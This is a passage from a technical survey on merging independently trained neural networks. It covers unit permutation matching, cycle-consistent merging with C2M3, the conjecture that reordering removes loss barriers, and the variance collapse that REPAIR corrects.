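Even with weight matching, separate matchings of several networks can contradict each other. Suppose that A, B and C each have a layer with two units, and that each unit's incoming weights form an arrow in a plane. The arrows point in these directions:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 180° |
| B | 60° | 240° |
| C | 120° | 300° |

Matching A with B pairs unit 1 with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, since the units in each pair are only 60° apart. B and C match the same way. But C's unit 1 is 120° from A's unit 1 and only 60° from A's unit 2, so matching C with A swaps the units. Following the matches from A's unit 1 to B, then to C and back to A, therefore leads to A's unit 2. Each matching is the best possible for its own two networks, but the three are inconsistent with one another.

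Crisostomi and colleagues measured this inconsistency in trained networks. They reordered one network using the matchings from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, then compared the result with the original. If the matchings were consistent, the two would be identical. With the algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues, the two networks were about 41 apart in weight space, and there was a loss barrier when interpolating between them. Even with only two networks, the matching from A to B need not be the reverse of the matching from B to A.

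Their method, C2M3, prevents this by never matching networks directly to each other. Each network has one ordering that relates it to a shared arrangement of units, which they call the universe. If P_A and P_B are the matrices that take units from the universe to A and to B, the matching from A to B is P_B P_Aᵀ. Going around the cycle then gives

(P_A P_Cᵀ)(P_C P_Bᵀ)(P_B P_Aᵀ) = P_A P_Aᵀ = I

because each permutation matrix cancels against its own transpose. Every unit returns to its starting position, whatever the individual orderings are.

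To find the orderings, C2M3 uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm to maximize the total weight similarity over all pairs of networks and all layers. In each round, it computes the gradient of the total for every ordering, solves a linear assignment problem to find the permutation that best follows that gradient, and moves part of the way towards it. When the total stops improving, it rearranges all the networks into the universe and averages them. The method makes no random choices, so it gives the same answer every time. For two networks, it performs about as well as weight matching.

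Ainsworth and colleagues had proposed a simpler procedure for several networks, MergeMany, which matches each network in turn to the average of the others until nothing changes. When five networks that classify digits were merged this way, the result had a lower test loss than any of them (0.073 against 0.111 for the best) but slightly lower accuracy. Crisostomi and colleagues compared the two methods by merging five networks with different random starting weights. The table gives test accuracies with and without the rescaling of activations that Jordan and colleagues introduced. EMNIST here is a set of handwritten letters.

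| Task | Network | No matching | MergeMany | MergeMany, rescaled | C2M3 | C2M3, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | feedforward | 3% | 86% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| EMNIST | ResNet-20, 2 times wider | 4% | 3% | 3% | 27% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20, 2 times wider | 10% | 37% | 50% | 40% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 10% | 10% | 57% | 11% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20, 4 times wider | 1% | 28% | 22% | 30% | 46% |
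| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20, 16 times wider | 1% | 38% | 35% | 39% | 49% |

Before rescaling, C2M3 is usually only one to three points ahead of MergeMany. Most of its advantage appears after rescaling, which needs meaningful original networks as a reference. C2M3 has these because it averages the rearranged networks directly, whereas MergeMany repeatedly matches networks to averages.

A simpler way to get consistent matchings is to match all the other networks to one reference network, but the result depends heavily on which one is chosen. For five ResNet-20 networks, the average scored 65.3% with the worst reference and 78.8% with the best. C2M3, which needs no reference, scored 78.9%.

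Consistency is a disadvantage when some of the networks average poorly with each other. Crisostomi and colleagues merged three publicly available ResNet-50 networks that had learned ImageNet under different training recipes. After rescaling, MergeMany reached 30% accuracy and C2M3 only 7%. Some pairs of such networks average well and others hardly at all, and because C2M3 has to satisfy every pair at once, the worst pair can lower the accuracy of the whole merge. C2M3 is also slower on small networks. It took 33 seconds to merge three ResNet-20 networks of standard width, while MergeMany took 1.2 seconds. At 16 times the width, C2M3 was faster, taking 716 seconds compared with 892 for MergeMany.

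## How much of the loss barrier does matching remove?

Matching can remove the whole barrier between separately trained networks, but so far it has done so only on easy tasks or with very wide networks. At standard width on ImageNet, a large barrier remains. These results also bear on a conjecture that ordinarily trained networks differ essentially only in the order of their units.

### The conjecture

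Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that one can reorder the units of most networks found by SGD so that no loss barrier remains between any two of the networks. These networks would then all lie in a single basin, which appears many times in weight space only because each network's units can be ordered in many ways.

The formal version covers only networks above some minimum width and does not specify that width. It also does not account for the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units. SGD tends to balance a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, which makes some scales more likely than others, but it does not make any ordering of the units more likely than another.

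The researchers proved a limited version for networks with one hidden layer of h units and random, untrained weights. For two such networks, there is very probably an ordering that makes the interpolated network's output nearly equal to the weighted average of the two outputs. The difference is at most of the order of

h^(−1/(2d + 4))

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs. The bound shrinks as the layer gets wider, but extremely slowly. For an image of 784 pixels the exponent is −1/1572, so halving the bound takes about 10^473 times as many units. The theorem shows that width can help in principle, but gives no useful estimate of how much width a real network needs.

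### Comparing trained networks with shuffled copies

Nobody can test the conjecture by trying every ordering of the units, since even a layer of 16 units has about 2 × 10^13 orderings. Entezari and colleagues started by measuring the barriers between networks with their units in the original order. The table gives the rise in training error at the midpoint, in percentage points. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

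| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 1,024 units | 1.7 | 31.7 | 48.6 | 79.7 |
| Two convolutional layers, 1,024 channels | 1.6 | 10.0 | 31.0 | 48.6 |
| VGG-16 | 89.6 | 87.9 | 89.8 | 98.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.5 | 84.4 | 89.7 | 99.0 |

For the two shallow networks, the barrier was higher on harder tasks. As these networks got wider, the barrier rose, peaked at about the width at which the network could just fit its training data, and then fell. Adding layers raised the barrier quickly. For VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the midpoint performed close to guessing on every task, even MNIST, and widening the networks within the tested range made no difference.

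The researchers then made shuffled copies of a single trained network. Reordering the units can always remove the barrier between two such copies, so the conjecture holds for them by construction. If networks from different seeds had the same pattern of barriers as the copies, that would suggest that they too differ mainly in the order of their units. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two patterns were very similar. In the shallow networks, the barriers rose and fell with width and depth in almost the same way for both groups.

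They also searched for good orderings of the units with simulated annealing, which tries random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. Searching over five networks at once hardly lowered the barriers. With only two networks, the search lowered them considerably on MNIST and SVHN, by similar amounts for separately trained networks and for shuffled copies. The search didn't help much with deeper networks.

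Ainsworth and colleagues objected that this comparison can't establish the conjecture, because networks that differ in more than the order of their units could have barriers as high as those between shuffled copies. The objection is strongest for VGG-16 and ResNet-18, where both barriers were so close to the maximum possible that they could hardly have differed. To support the conjecture directly, one has to find orderings that remove the barrier.

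### What weight matching achieved

Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks, A and B, from different random weights and with different data orders. They then reordered B's units to match A's and measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. For MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 512 units, all three matching methods removed the barrier. With two of them, weight matching and the straight-through estimator, the midpoint had a lower test loss than either endpoint.

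On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks of standard width still had barriers after weight matching. The barrier shrank as the networks got wider and reached zero for the widest ResNet-20 networks, which had 32 times the standard number of channels. This was the first time anyone had connected two separately trained ResNets without a barrier. However, the networks used layer normalization instead of the usual batch normalization, and Jordan and colleagues found that matched ResNets with batch normalization average badly unless one also rescales their activations.

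Kiss and colleagues later confirmed that the barrier is hard to remove in narrow networks. After they applied weight matching to pairs of ResNet-20 networks, the barriers were still large at one and two times the standard width.

On ImageNet, Ainsworth and colleagues matched a single pair of ResNet-50 networks, one downloaded and one they had trained themselves. Weight matching reduced the loss barrier by 67%. The average of the matched networks had an accuracy of 51%, far below the roughly 77% that Jordan and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks reached before averaging.

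Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that ResNet-50 was too narrow for a dataset as complex as ImageNet, and Jordan and colleagues' results support this. After matching and rescaling, the midpoint of two standard ResNet-50 networks was 20.1 points less accurate than the endpoints, compared with 12.9 points for networks twice as wide. The wider version has 2,048 channels in its last block, while a ResNet-20 with only 1,024 had almost no barrier on CIFAR-10. The width needed to remove the barrier therefore seems to grow with the difficulty of the task, and none of the ImageNet networks in these experiments were wide enough.

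Width could help partly because a unit in a wide layer has more candidates for a partner, so its best match is probably closer. However, the barrier doesn't have to fall steadily as width grows. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate another network. In their analysis, the barrier that remains after the best reordering of units falls, rises and falls again as width increases, a pattern called double descent.

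Ainsworth and colleagues list some failures that width doesn't explain. Their methods failed for VGG networks even on MNIST, the easiest of these tasks, and for feedforward networks on MNIST when the learning rate was too low with SGD or too high with Adam.

### Why a failed search proves little

A matching method may fail to find an ordering without a barrier when one exists, because it examines only a tiny fraction of the possible orderings. Even the ordering that brings two networks closest together may not be the one with the lowest barrier.

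In Entezari and colleagues' experiments, simulated annealing could not lower the barrier between shuffled copies of one VGG or ResNet, even though undoing the shuffle would have removed it completely.

Networks early in training are another example. Ainsworth and colleagues matched feedforward networks at successive points during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found barriers that were high at first but gradually disappeared, and concluded that linear connectivity emerges during training. But Sharma and colleagues found that the right ordering of units can exist long before weight matching can find it.

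In one experiment, pairs of VGG-16 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and matched only at the end of training. The resulting ordering of units was then applied to checkpoints saved during training. Without matching, the error barrier between the finished networks was around 70%. With the final ordering, the barrier was between 3% and 8% at every point in training. Weight matching run directly on the checkpoints failed until about epoch 80 of 150.

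This seems to be because weight matching depends on large weights, which develop late in training. Removing the smallest weights before matching did little harm, but removing the same number at random was harmful. Layers near the input also settled into their final ordering sooner than deeper layers. Activation matching could find a good ordering earlier in training than weight matching could. Benzing and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that an ordering from the end of training also connected the untrained networks.

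These examples show that a failed search is weak evidence against a good ordering, but not that one exists for standard ResNets on ImageNet. The conjecture is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify a minimum width, so any failure could mean that the network was too narrow. Ainsworth and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. The evidence for it therefore consists of successes and the trend with width, both much stronger for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet.

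### Two networks that no reordering can connect

For a very small network, one can check every ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues used this to construct two accurate networks that no reordering connects. The task is to classify points (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. A point is positive if x₁ is below zero and x₂ is above zero. Both networks have two hidden layers of two units:

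| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 − x₁ and relu(−x₂) | relu(x₁) and x₂ + 1 |
| Second hidden layer | relu(x₁) and relu(−x₂) | relu(x₁) and relu(−x₂) |
| Output | −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂) | −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂) |

The networks predict "positive" when the output is at least zero, which happens exactly when x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. Both networks are therefore always right, and they compute the same function. But they test the inputs in a different order. A tests x₂ in the first layer and passes x₁ along as 1 − x₁, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is never negative. A then tests x₁ in the second layer. B tests x₁ in the first layer, where it passes x₂ along, and tests x₂ in the second.

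With two layers of two units, B's units can be ordered in four ways. The order of the second layer doesn't change the midpoint's output. If the first layer keeps its order, A's and B's first-layer weights cancel in the average, and the midpoint outputs −1 for every point. If the first layer is swapped, the midpoint outputs −relu(x₁ − x₂), so it predicts "positive" whenever x₁ is no larger than x₂. This labels half the square positive instead of a quarter. Each of the four midpoints mislabels a quarter of the points.

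Reordering moves units within a layer, so it can't help when two networks do the same job in different layers. Ainsworth and colleagues expect that one could build the same mismatch into larger networks, such as ResNets in which some layers do nothing.

This example doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only wide networks that SGD is likely to find. The networks in the example are as narrow as they could reasonably be, and Ainsworth and colleagues chose the weights by hand. Nothing suggests that training would often produce such a pair. The example does show that the conjecture needs its restriction to trained networks. If reordering units can connect separately trained networks, part of the reason must be how SGD chooses among solutions, and Ainsworth and colleagues leave open how it does so.

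### One ordering for each pair, or one for each network

Sharma and colleagues pointed out that researchers had been using the conjecture to mean different things. They separated three claims:

- **Weak connectivity:** for any two networks, there is an ordering of one that removes the barrier to the other. A third network may require a different ordering.
- **Simultaneous weak connectivity:** given two sequences of networks, such as the checkpoints of two training runs, one ordering connects every checkpoint in the first sequence to the corresponding one in the second.
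- **Strong connectivity:** each network has a single ordering, and once all the networks are in these orderings, there is no barrier between any two of them.

The single-basin picture requires strong connectivity, as does averaging three or more networks without a barrier between any of them. Experiments such as those of Ainsworth and colleagues matched separate pairs, so they support only weak connectivity, and only for sufficiently wide networks. The theorem about untrained networks also establishes only weak connectivity, because its ordering of the units depends on both networks. Crisostomi and colleagues measured inconsistent matchings, which show that the difference between weak and strong connectivity is real.

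The formal conjecture in the 2021 paper is stronger than any of these three claims. Under it, each network has one ordering of its units that removes its barrier to every other network, while the other network stays as trained. Let A′ be network A in that ordering. A′ would have no barrier to any network B, or to the original A, since A is also in the set. One could therefore go from A to any B along two straight lines of low loss, through A′, without reordering A or B. Sharma and colleagues know of no direct evidence for this and think the informal wording is closer to what Entezari and colleagues intended.

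Their experiment with checkpoints supports the simultaneous version, because a single ordering lowered the barrier throughout two training runs. A barrier of 3% to 8% is much lower than 70%, but not zero. Sharma and colleagues call such networks "essentially" linearly connected, which is a looser standard than Frankle and colleagues' two-point allowance.

The ordering that aligned A and B also aligned related networks. The researchers copied A and B after about epoch 5 and finished training the copies on differently ordered data, and the original pair's ordering aligned the copies too. It even aligned sparse versions of A and B, made by repeatedly pruning and retraining until most of the weights were gone. The researchers could also use the ordering to choose which weights to keep in B, based on those kept in A. After retraining with only about 7% of its weights, B was still as accurate as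 the full network. Weight matching applied directly to the sparse networks did worse, another case where a search failed to find an ordering that exists.

The evidence for strong connectivity is weaker. Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, matched A and B separately to C, and measured the barrier between A and B. If one ordering per network were enough and matching found it, this barrier would be as low as after matching A and B directly. The barrier fell as VGG-16 and ResNet-20 became wider, but it remained much higher than after direct matching. The indirect and direct orderings also did not become more similar with width. The researchers conjecture that strong connectivity holds for very wide networks, but they found only a trend in that direction, and the matching methods may partly cause the remaining barrier.

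They also found that a network's stability from the start is a poor guide to whether matching will connect runs from different seeds. A network is stable from the start if two copies of it, trained from the same initial weights on different data orders, stay linearly connected. With a very low learning rate, VGG-16 was stable from the start, but neither matching method connected networks from different seeds. With a high learning rate and no weight decay, it was not stable from the start, but activation matching succeeded.

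### Merging networks trained on different data

Matching would be especially useful if it could combine networks that have learned different things, for instance when two hospitals can't share their patients' data. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this by splitting the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 into two halves. One half contained 20% of the images from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the other half had the opposite proportions. They trained a ResNet-20 on each half and combined the two networks with weight matching, which needs no access to the images.

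With matching, some interpolated networks had a much lower loss on the full test set than without it, and a lower loss than either original network. The best, at a mixing share of about 0.3, had a loss of 1.73. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, but it was no more accurate than the original networks. An ensemble of the two original networks did better, as did a single network trained on all the data.

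Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with standard batch normalization and rescaled the activations of the interpolated networks to correct their variance. Their best loss was 1.30, again at a share of 0.3, and the best merged networks were now more accurate than both originals too. Rescaling doesn't account for the whole improvement from 1.73 to 1.30, because ResNets with batch normalization are also better to begin with.

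The best result came at 0.3, which suggests that some loss barrier remained near the middle. The two halves of the data mirror each other, so one would expect an equal mixture to be best if there were no barrier. Kiss and colleagues cite the original plot as an early example of the small gains they found near the endpoints of matched pairs.

A network trained on four times as many images from one group of classes as from the rest predicts those classes too often. Jordan and colleagues corrected this in one of the original networks by scaling down its scores for the overrepresented classes until its predictions on the test images were balanced. The corrected network did better than the best merged network, even though it had learned from only half the data. Much of the gain from merging could therefore come from cancelling the two networks' opposite biases, so the experiment is weak evidence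 that the merged network combined what the two had learned about the images.

The test was also fairly mild, since both networks had seen all 100 classes. Ito and colleagues report that weight matching struggles when the training data differ more, as when one network is trained on digits and the other on clothing, or when two networks are trained on separate sets of five CIFAR-10 classes. They could merge such networks by reordering the units so that the two networks interfere with each other as little as possible, instead of making the networks as similar as possible.

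## Why does the signal fade inside an averaged network, and how is it restored?

Even when the units are well matched, the midpoint of two deep networks often performs badly. Jordan and colleagues found that its units respond less to the input with each layer, until the last layers produce almost the same activations for every image. They call this variance collapse. Rescaling the units corrects much of this without further training.

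### Variance collapse

To measure the collapse, Jordan and colleagues passed a batch of training images through the midpoint network and computed the variance of each unit's activation across the images. They added up the variances in each layer and divided the total by the average total for the same layer in A and B. A ratio of 1 means the layer's activations vary as much in the midpoint as they do, on average, in A and B.

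In a matched feedforward network with 35 layers, trained on MNIST, the ratio fell to nearly zero by the last layer. It fell by more than a factor of ten in matched VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and matched ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. The ratio seemed to fall further without matching.

The output layer computes its scores from the last hidden layer. If that layer's activations barely change from one image to the next, the scores barely change either, and the network gives almost every image the same label.

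### Why averaging reduces the variance

Consider one unit in the first hidden layer. Its preactivation is the weighted sum it computes before applying ReLU. A, B and the midpoint all receive the same image, so the midpoint's preactivation is exactly the average of the other two:

X_M = ½(X_A + X_B)

If X_A and X_B have standard deviations s_A and s_B (the square roots of their variances) and correlation r across images, then

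Var(X_M) = ¼(s_A² + s_B² + 2r · s_A · s_B)

When both standard deviations equal s, this simplifies to

Var(X_M) = ((1 + r)/2) · s²

For example, suppose A's unit gives 1, 1, −1 and −1 for four images, and B's unit gives 1, −1, 1 and −1. Each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is zero. Their average gives 1, 0, 0 and −1, which has a variance of ½, because the responses cancel on the two images where the units differ.

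The correlation between matched units is typically about 0.4, so the midpoint's unit keeps 70% of the variance and loses 30%. If every layer lost the same share, the losses would multiply:

| Correlation r | Variance left after one layer | After ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the one-layer column follows from the formula, which is exact only for the first layer. In the second layer, the midpoint's weights multiply the midpoint's own activations, which have already shrunk, rather than those of A or B. ReLU adds another discrepancy because the ReLU of an average generally differs from the average of the ReLUs. Jordan and colleagues say they can't extend the calculation rigorously to deeper layers. Their evidence that the shrinkage compounds is the measured decline with depth.

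### How REPAIR corrects the activations

Their correction method, REPAIR, gives each channel of an interpolated network the mean and standard deviation that its two parents would lead one to expect. For a mixing share λ, the targets are

mean(X_λ) = (1 − λ) · mean(X_A) + λ · mean(X_B)

std(X_λ) = (1 − λ) · std(X_A) + λ · std(X_B)

In VGG networks, the researchers correct the preactivations of every convolutional layer. In ResNets, they also correct the output of every residual block.

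There are two versions of the method. The first uses a formula. In the first layer, the mean is already on target, so the unit only needs to vary more, by a factor of

β = [(1 − λ)s_A + λs_B] / √[(1 − λ)²s_A² + λ²s_B² + 2λ(1 − λ)Cov(X_A, X_B)]

The numerator is the target standard deviation, and the denominator is the unit's actual standard deviation. At the midpoint, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.4, β is 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. Once data have passed through A and B, the formula gives a correction for any mixing share.

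The formula is only an approximation in deeper layers, but it worked well for matched feedforward networks on MNIST. Without it, midpoints exceeded 90% accuracy only up to a depth of 6 layers, whereas with it some networks of up to 27 layers did. The formula was not enough for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Other merging methods have the same weakness. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) describes it for RegMean and related methods, which compute each merged layer from activations recorded in the original networks. Merging the early layers changes the inputs to later layers, so the recorded activations no longer match those inputs. *CrossMean* (2026) therefore uses a statistic that pairs each layer's inputs in the original networks with its inputs in the merged one.

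The second version of REPAIR avoids the problem by taking measurements inside the interpolated network itself:

1. Pass about 5,000 training images through A and B, and record the mean and standard deviation of each chosen channel.
2. Insert a batch normalization layer after each chosen part of the interpolated network. Set the layer's output scale to the target standard deviation and its shift to the target mean.
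3. Pass about 5,000 training images through the interpolated network. The new layers bring each channel to mean 0 and variance 1, then apply the targets, so every later layer receives corrected inputs. Meanwhile, they record the mean and standard deviation each channel had before correction.
4. Freeze the recorded values and fold each new layer into the weights before it.

The last step works because a frozen normalization layer only multiplies and adds. Suppose a channel computes w · x + b, its recorded mean and standard deviation are m and d, and the targets are t and s. The corrected channel computes

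(s/d)(w · x + b − m) + t

which is what a channel with weights (s/d)w and bias (s/d)(b − m) + t would compute. If m = 0.5, d = 0.6, t = 0.8 and s = 1.8, the weights triple and the bias becomes 3b − 0.7. The final network has the same shape as A and B, and the procedure needs no labels.

In a network that already has batch normalization after every convolution, correcting only the convolutions is equivalent to recomputing the recorded batch normalization statistics. Izmailov and colleagues recomputed these statistics in 2018 for averages of networks from a single training run. Jordan and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to do so for averages of independently trained networks.

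### How much accuracy REPAIR recovers

The table gives test accuracies at the midpoint of matched pairs, before and after the second version of REPAIR.

| Network | Task | Matching only | Matching and REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
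| ResNet-50, 2 times wider | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The ResNet-18 endpoints on CIFAR-10 had 95.5% accuracy, so REPAIR removed nearly the whole barrier there. On ImageNet, it removed 74% of the barrier for ResNet-50.

Correcting the residual blocks also matters. With only the convolutions corrected, the ResNet-50 midpoint reached 53.2%. A block's output is the sum of two signals, so its variance depends on how they correlate and can be wrong even if each convolution has the right variance.

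Widening the networks did not prevent the collapse, as the ResNet-20 row shows, but it made the correction more effective. Jordan and colleagues trained feedforward networks with ten layers of 32 to 2,048 units, and ResNet-20 networks at 1 to 16 times the standard width, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. REPAIR reduced the barrier in every case, and the barrier shrank as the networks got wider. For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the barrier without REPAIR grew as depth increased from 11 to 19 layers. With REPAIR, it was small and roughly the same at every depth, as one would expect if compounding losses were the cause.

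REPAIR can't restore everything that averaging loses. Multiplying a channel by a constant makes its responses larger but doesn't change which images it responds to. In the four-image example, the averaged unit outputs 0 for two of the images, and no rescaling can recover how A's unit responded to them.

### Batch normalization and layer normalization

Networks with layer normalization lose much less accuracy when averaged than networks with batch normalization. At 8 times the standard width, the midpoint of two matched ResNet-20 networks with layer normalization scored 90.3% on CIFAR-10 before REPAIR and 93.2% after it. With batch normalization, the scores were 32.3% and 94.4%.

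Once training ends, batch normalization uses the mean and variance it recorded during training. In an averaged network, these records describe the parents' activations, which vary more than its own, so the network divides by too large a standard deviation and the shrinkage carries over to the next layer. Layer normalization instead computes a new mean and standard deviation for every input, across all the units of the layer. If the whole layer shrinks by the same factor, layer normalization divides by a smaller number and cancels the shrinkage. It can't correct channels that shrink by different amounts, which may be why REPAIR still helped a little.

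Jordan and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, but a later measurement supports it. In *Vanishing Feature*, Qu and Horvath (2024) recomputed the batch normalization statistics of an averaged VGG-16 and found that the standard deviations fell sharply while the means hardly changed.

The difference also helps reconcile two earlier papers. Singh and Jaggi matched two ResNet-18 networks with accuracies of 93.11% and 93.20% on CIFAR-10. Their midpoint scored 77.00%, up from 18.49% without matching but still 16 points below the endpoints. They had to train the midpoint further to close the gap, which raised it to 93.78%. Ainsworth and colleagues, however, removed the barrier between wide ResNets on the same task without further training. Activation matching, one of the methods that worked for them, is a special case of Singh and Jaggi's approach.

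Jordan and colleagues noticed that Ainsworth and colleagues' released code used layer normalization instead of batch normalization, and concluded that this explained the contradiction. The explanation is slightly more complicated, because Singh and Jaggi's appendix says that they skipped batch normalization in these experiments. But without any normalization, nothing stops the signal from shrinking either. In Jordan and colleagues' own tests, ResNets without normalization also needed REPAIR, and only those with layer normalization had fairly low barriers before it. Width probably contributed too, since Ainsworth and colleagues needed 32 times the standard width to remove the barrier completely.

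The 77% figure is uncertain because another table in Singh and Jaggi's appendix gives 67.46% for a midpoint of networks with the same two accuracies.

In Jordan and colleagues' setup, ordinary ResNet-20 networks were less accurate with layer normalization (92.4%) than with batch normalization (93.6%). On ImageNet, Ainsworth and colleagues used standard ResNet-50 networks with batch normalization. At Jordan and colleagues' suggestion, they recomputed the batch normalization statistics after averaging, so their midpoint accuracy of 51% already reflects part of the correction.

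### Is a corrected midpoint still on the straight line?

Once REPAIR has changed the weights, they are usually no longer the exact average of A's and B's weights. The correction does nothing at the endpoints, because each network already has its own target statistics. As the mixing share goes from 0 to 1, the corrected networks therefore follow a curved path from A to the reordered B.

Whether averaged networks need rescaling matters for the conjecture that reordering units is enough to remove the barrier between trained networks. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling goes beyond strictly linear interpolation, and that some such correction seems necessary at practical widths unless the networks use layer normalization. The clearest support for the conjecture as stated therefore comes from networks that needed no correction, such as Ainsworth and colleagues' very wide ResNets and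 their small digit classifiers.

A curved path of low loss is weaker evidence than a straight one, since researchers had already found curved paths between networks whose units they had not matched. But finding those paths required training, whereas REPAIR only sets two numbers per channel. A VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional channels, so REPAIR sets 8,448 numbers in a network with about 14.7 million weights. REPAIR also doesn't give a good midpoint unless the units are matched first. A low barrier after REPAIR is therefore still evidence that the matched networks have compatible features.

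With batch normalization, whether the repaired network is still an average depends on what counts as a weight. If one only recomputes the recorded statistics, every weight that gradient descent trained remains an exact average. This distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants a good merged network, but it might matter that REPAIR needs some training images, while weight matching needs no data. That could be a problem when the data are private.

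### Merging more than two networks

*Model Merging* reports that averaging also harms activations when there are more than two networks. The formula extends easily. If n units have equal variances and every pair has correlation r, their average keeps a share of

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

of the variance. With r = 0.4, this is 70% for two networks and 52% for five. This may be part of the reason why rescaling helped so much when Crisostomi and colleagues merged five networks.

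Jolicoeur-Martineau, Gervais and colleagues (2023), in *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)*, used REPAIR during training. One variant of their method replaces every network in a group with the group's average every few epochs and then continues training. REPAIR gave a small but consistent improvement. The gain was probably small because networks that restart from a common average don't have time to drift far apart.

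When the networks have learned different tasks, the average of their statistics may not be the right target. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) instead corrects the merged network separately for each task, so that its activations match those of the network trained on that task. This brought the merged network's internal representations closer to those of the individual networks and improved its performance.

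### Better matching and better corrections

Since the lost variance depends on r, another approach is to match the units more closely. *Harmony in Diversity* introduces CCA Merge, which pairs each unit of A with a mixture of B's units, chosen to make the correlations as high as possible. For standard VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10, the midpoint scored 82.65%, compared with 55.40% for the best of the other matching methods. The advantage was much smaller for ResNet-20 networks at 8 times the standard width on CIFAR-100, where the scores were 75.06% and 74.29%. The ResNet scores were measured after the batch normalization statistics had been recomputed.

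To find what remains when the signal fades, Qu and Horvath split each layer's activations into a part that depends on the input and a fixed offset, the layer's output when the input is all zeros. In averaged eight-layer networks without ReLU, the input-dependent part shrank towards zero with depth, while the offset grew and came to dominate the last layers.

In an averaged network, the input's contribution fades more than that of a bias added in a later layer, because it passes through more layers. Suppose averaging multiplies the signal by 0.8 in each layer. After ten layers, only 11% of the input's contribution is left. A bias added in the ninth layer has passed through just one more layer, so 80% of its contribution remains.

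The same reasoning suggests why residual connections help. If two layers each add their output to their input, the result without biases is

x + W₁x + W₂x + W₂W₁x

Only the last term passes through both layers and shrinks twice. Adding residual connections to networks without ReLU generally improved their averages.

REPAIR strengthens the input-dependent part, but it also adds an offset back when it sets the mean. Qu and Horvath tested three alternatives. Bias removal sets biases to zero, and worked best when limited to the last five or six layers. RESCALE multiplies each channel to reach the target standard deviation without adding an offset. Bias calibration, which needs no data, divides the sum of the two networks' biases in layer ℓ by 2^ℓ at the midpoint, instead of by 2 as in plain averaging, so that biases shrink with depth as the signal does. Very wide networks that can be averaged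 without matching show a similar shrinkage with depth.

For VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, all three did about equally well after weight matching, and better than REPAIR. The table compares REPAIR with two of them after activation matching. The endpoint networks scored 91.88% and 91.67%.

| Correction | Midpoint accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.50% |
| REPAIR | 39.09% |
| RESCALE | 84.68% |
| Bias calibration | 82.94% |

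Here REPAIR made the midpoint worse, which is hard to reconcile with the small barriers that Jordan and colleagues found for VGG networks on the same task. Different training settings may partly explain the discrepancy, since Qu and Horvath found that learning rate and weight decay affect how well networks merge. REPAIR remained the best correction for networks with residual connections and for ImageNet, so none of the alternatives replaces it in general.

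Every merged layer loses some signal, even after matching and rescaling. Qu and Horvath therefore tried merging only the later layers. Each image passes through the early layers of both networks separately, and the merged layers then process the combined result. When they kept the first 8 of VGG-16's 14 layers separate and applied RESCALE to the rest, accuracy was 92.43%, higher than that of either original network and close to the ensemble's 92.93%.

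This network is a compromise between an average and an ensemble. It has only 20% more weights than one endpoint, because most of VGG-16's weights are in its later layers, but it needs 67% more computation. On ImageNet, matching the endpoints' accuracy required keeping many more layers of ResNet-50 separate, which leaves less to gain from merging.

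## Do the activations of a matched average resemble those of its parents?

When two networks average well, the averaged network's hidden activations on each input are almost exactly the average of its parents' activations. Researchers have measured this in both spawned and matched pairs, but they disagree about how matching produces it. The proofs that matching lowers the barrier cover only simple networks or unrealistically wide ones.

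### Comparing the average with its parents

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, called this property layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC). Two networks have it if, for every layer and every mixing share λ, some positive number c satisfies

c · z(N(λ)) = (1 − λ) · z(A) + λ · z(B)

where z(W) stands for the layer's activations in the network with weights W. The activations of the interpolated network then point in the same direction as the mixture of the endpoints' activations, though they may be longer or shorter.

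The two-unit networks that compute |x| are a small example. For x = 1, A's hidden activations are (1, 0). If B is A with its units swapped, B's activations are (0, 1). The average of the two is (½, ½), but the midpoint's activations are (0, 0), so no value of c works. If B's units are instead in the same order as A's and differ only in scale, with activations (0.8, 0), the midpoint's activations are (0.9, 0), which is exactly the average. The midpoint outputs 1.0125, while A and B both output 1, so LLFC holds in the output layer with c = 0.988.

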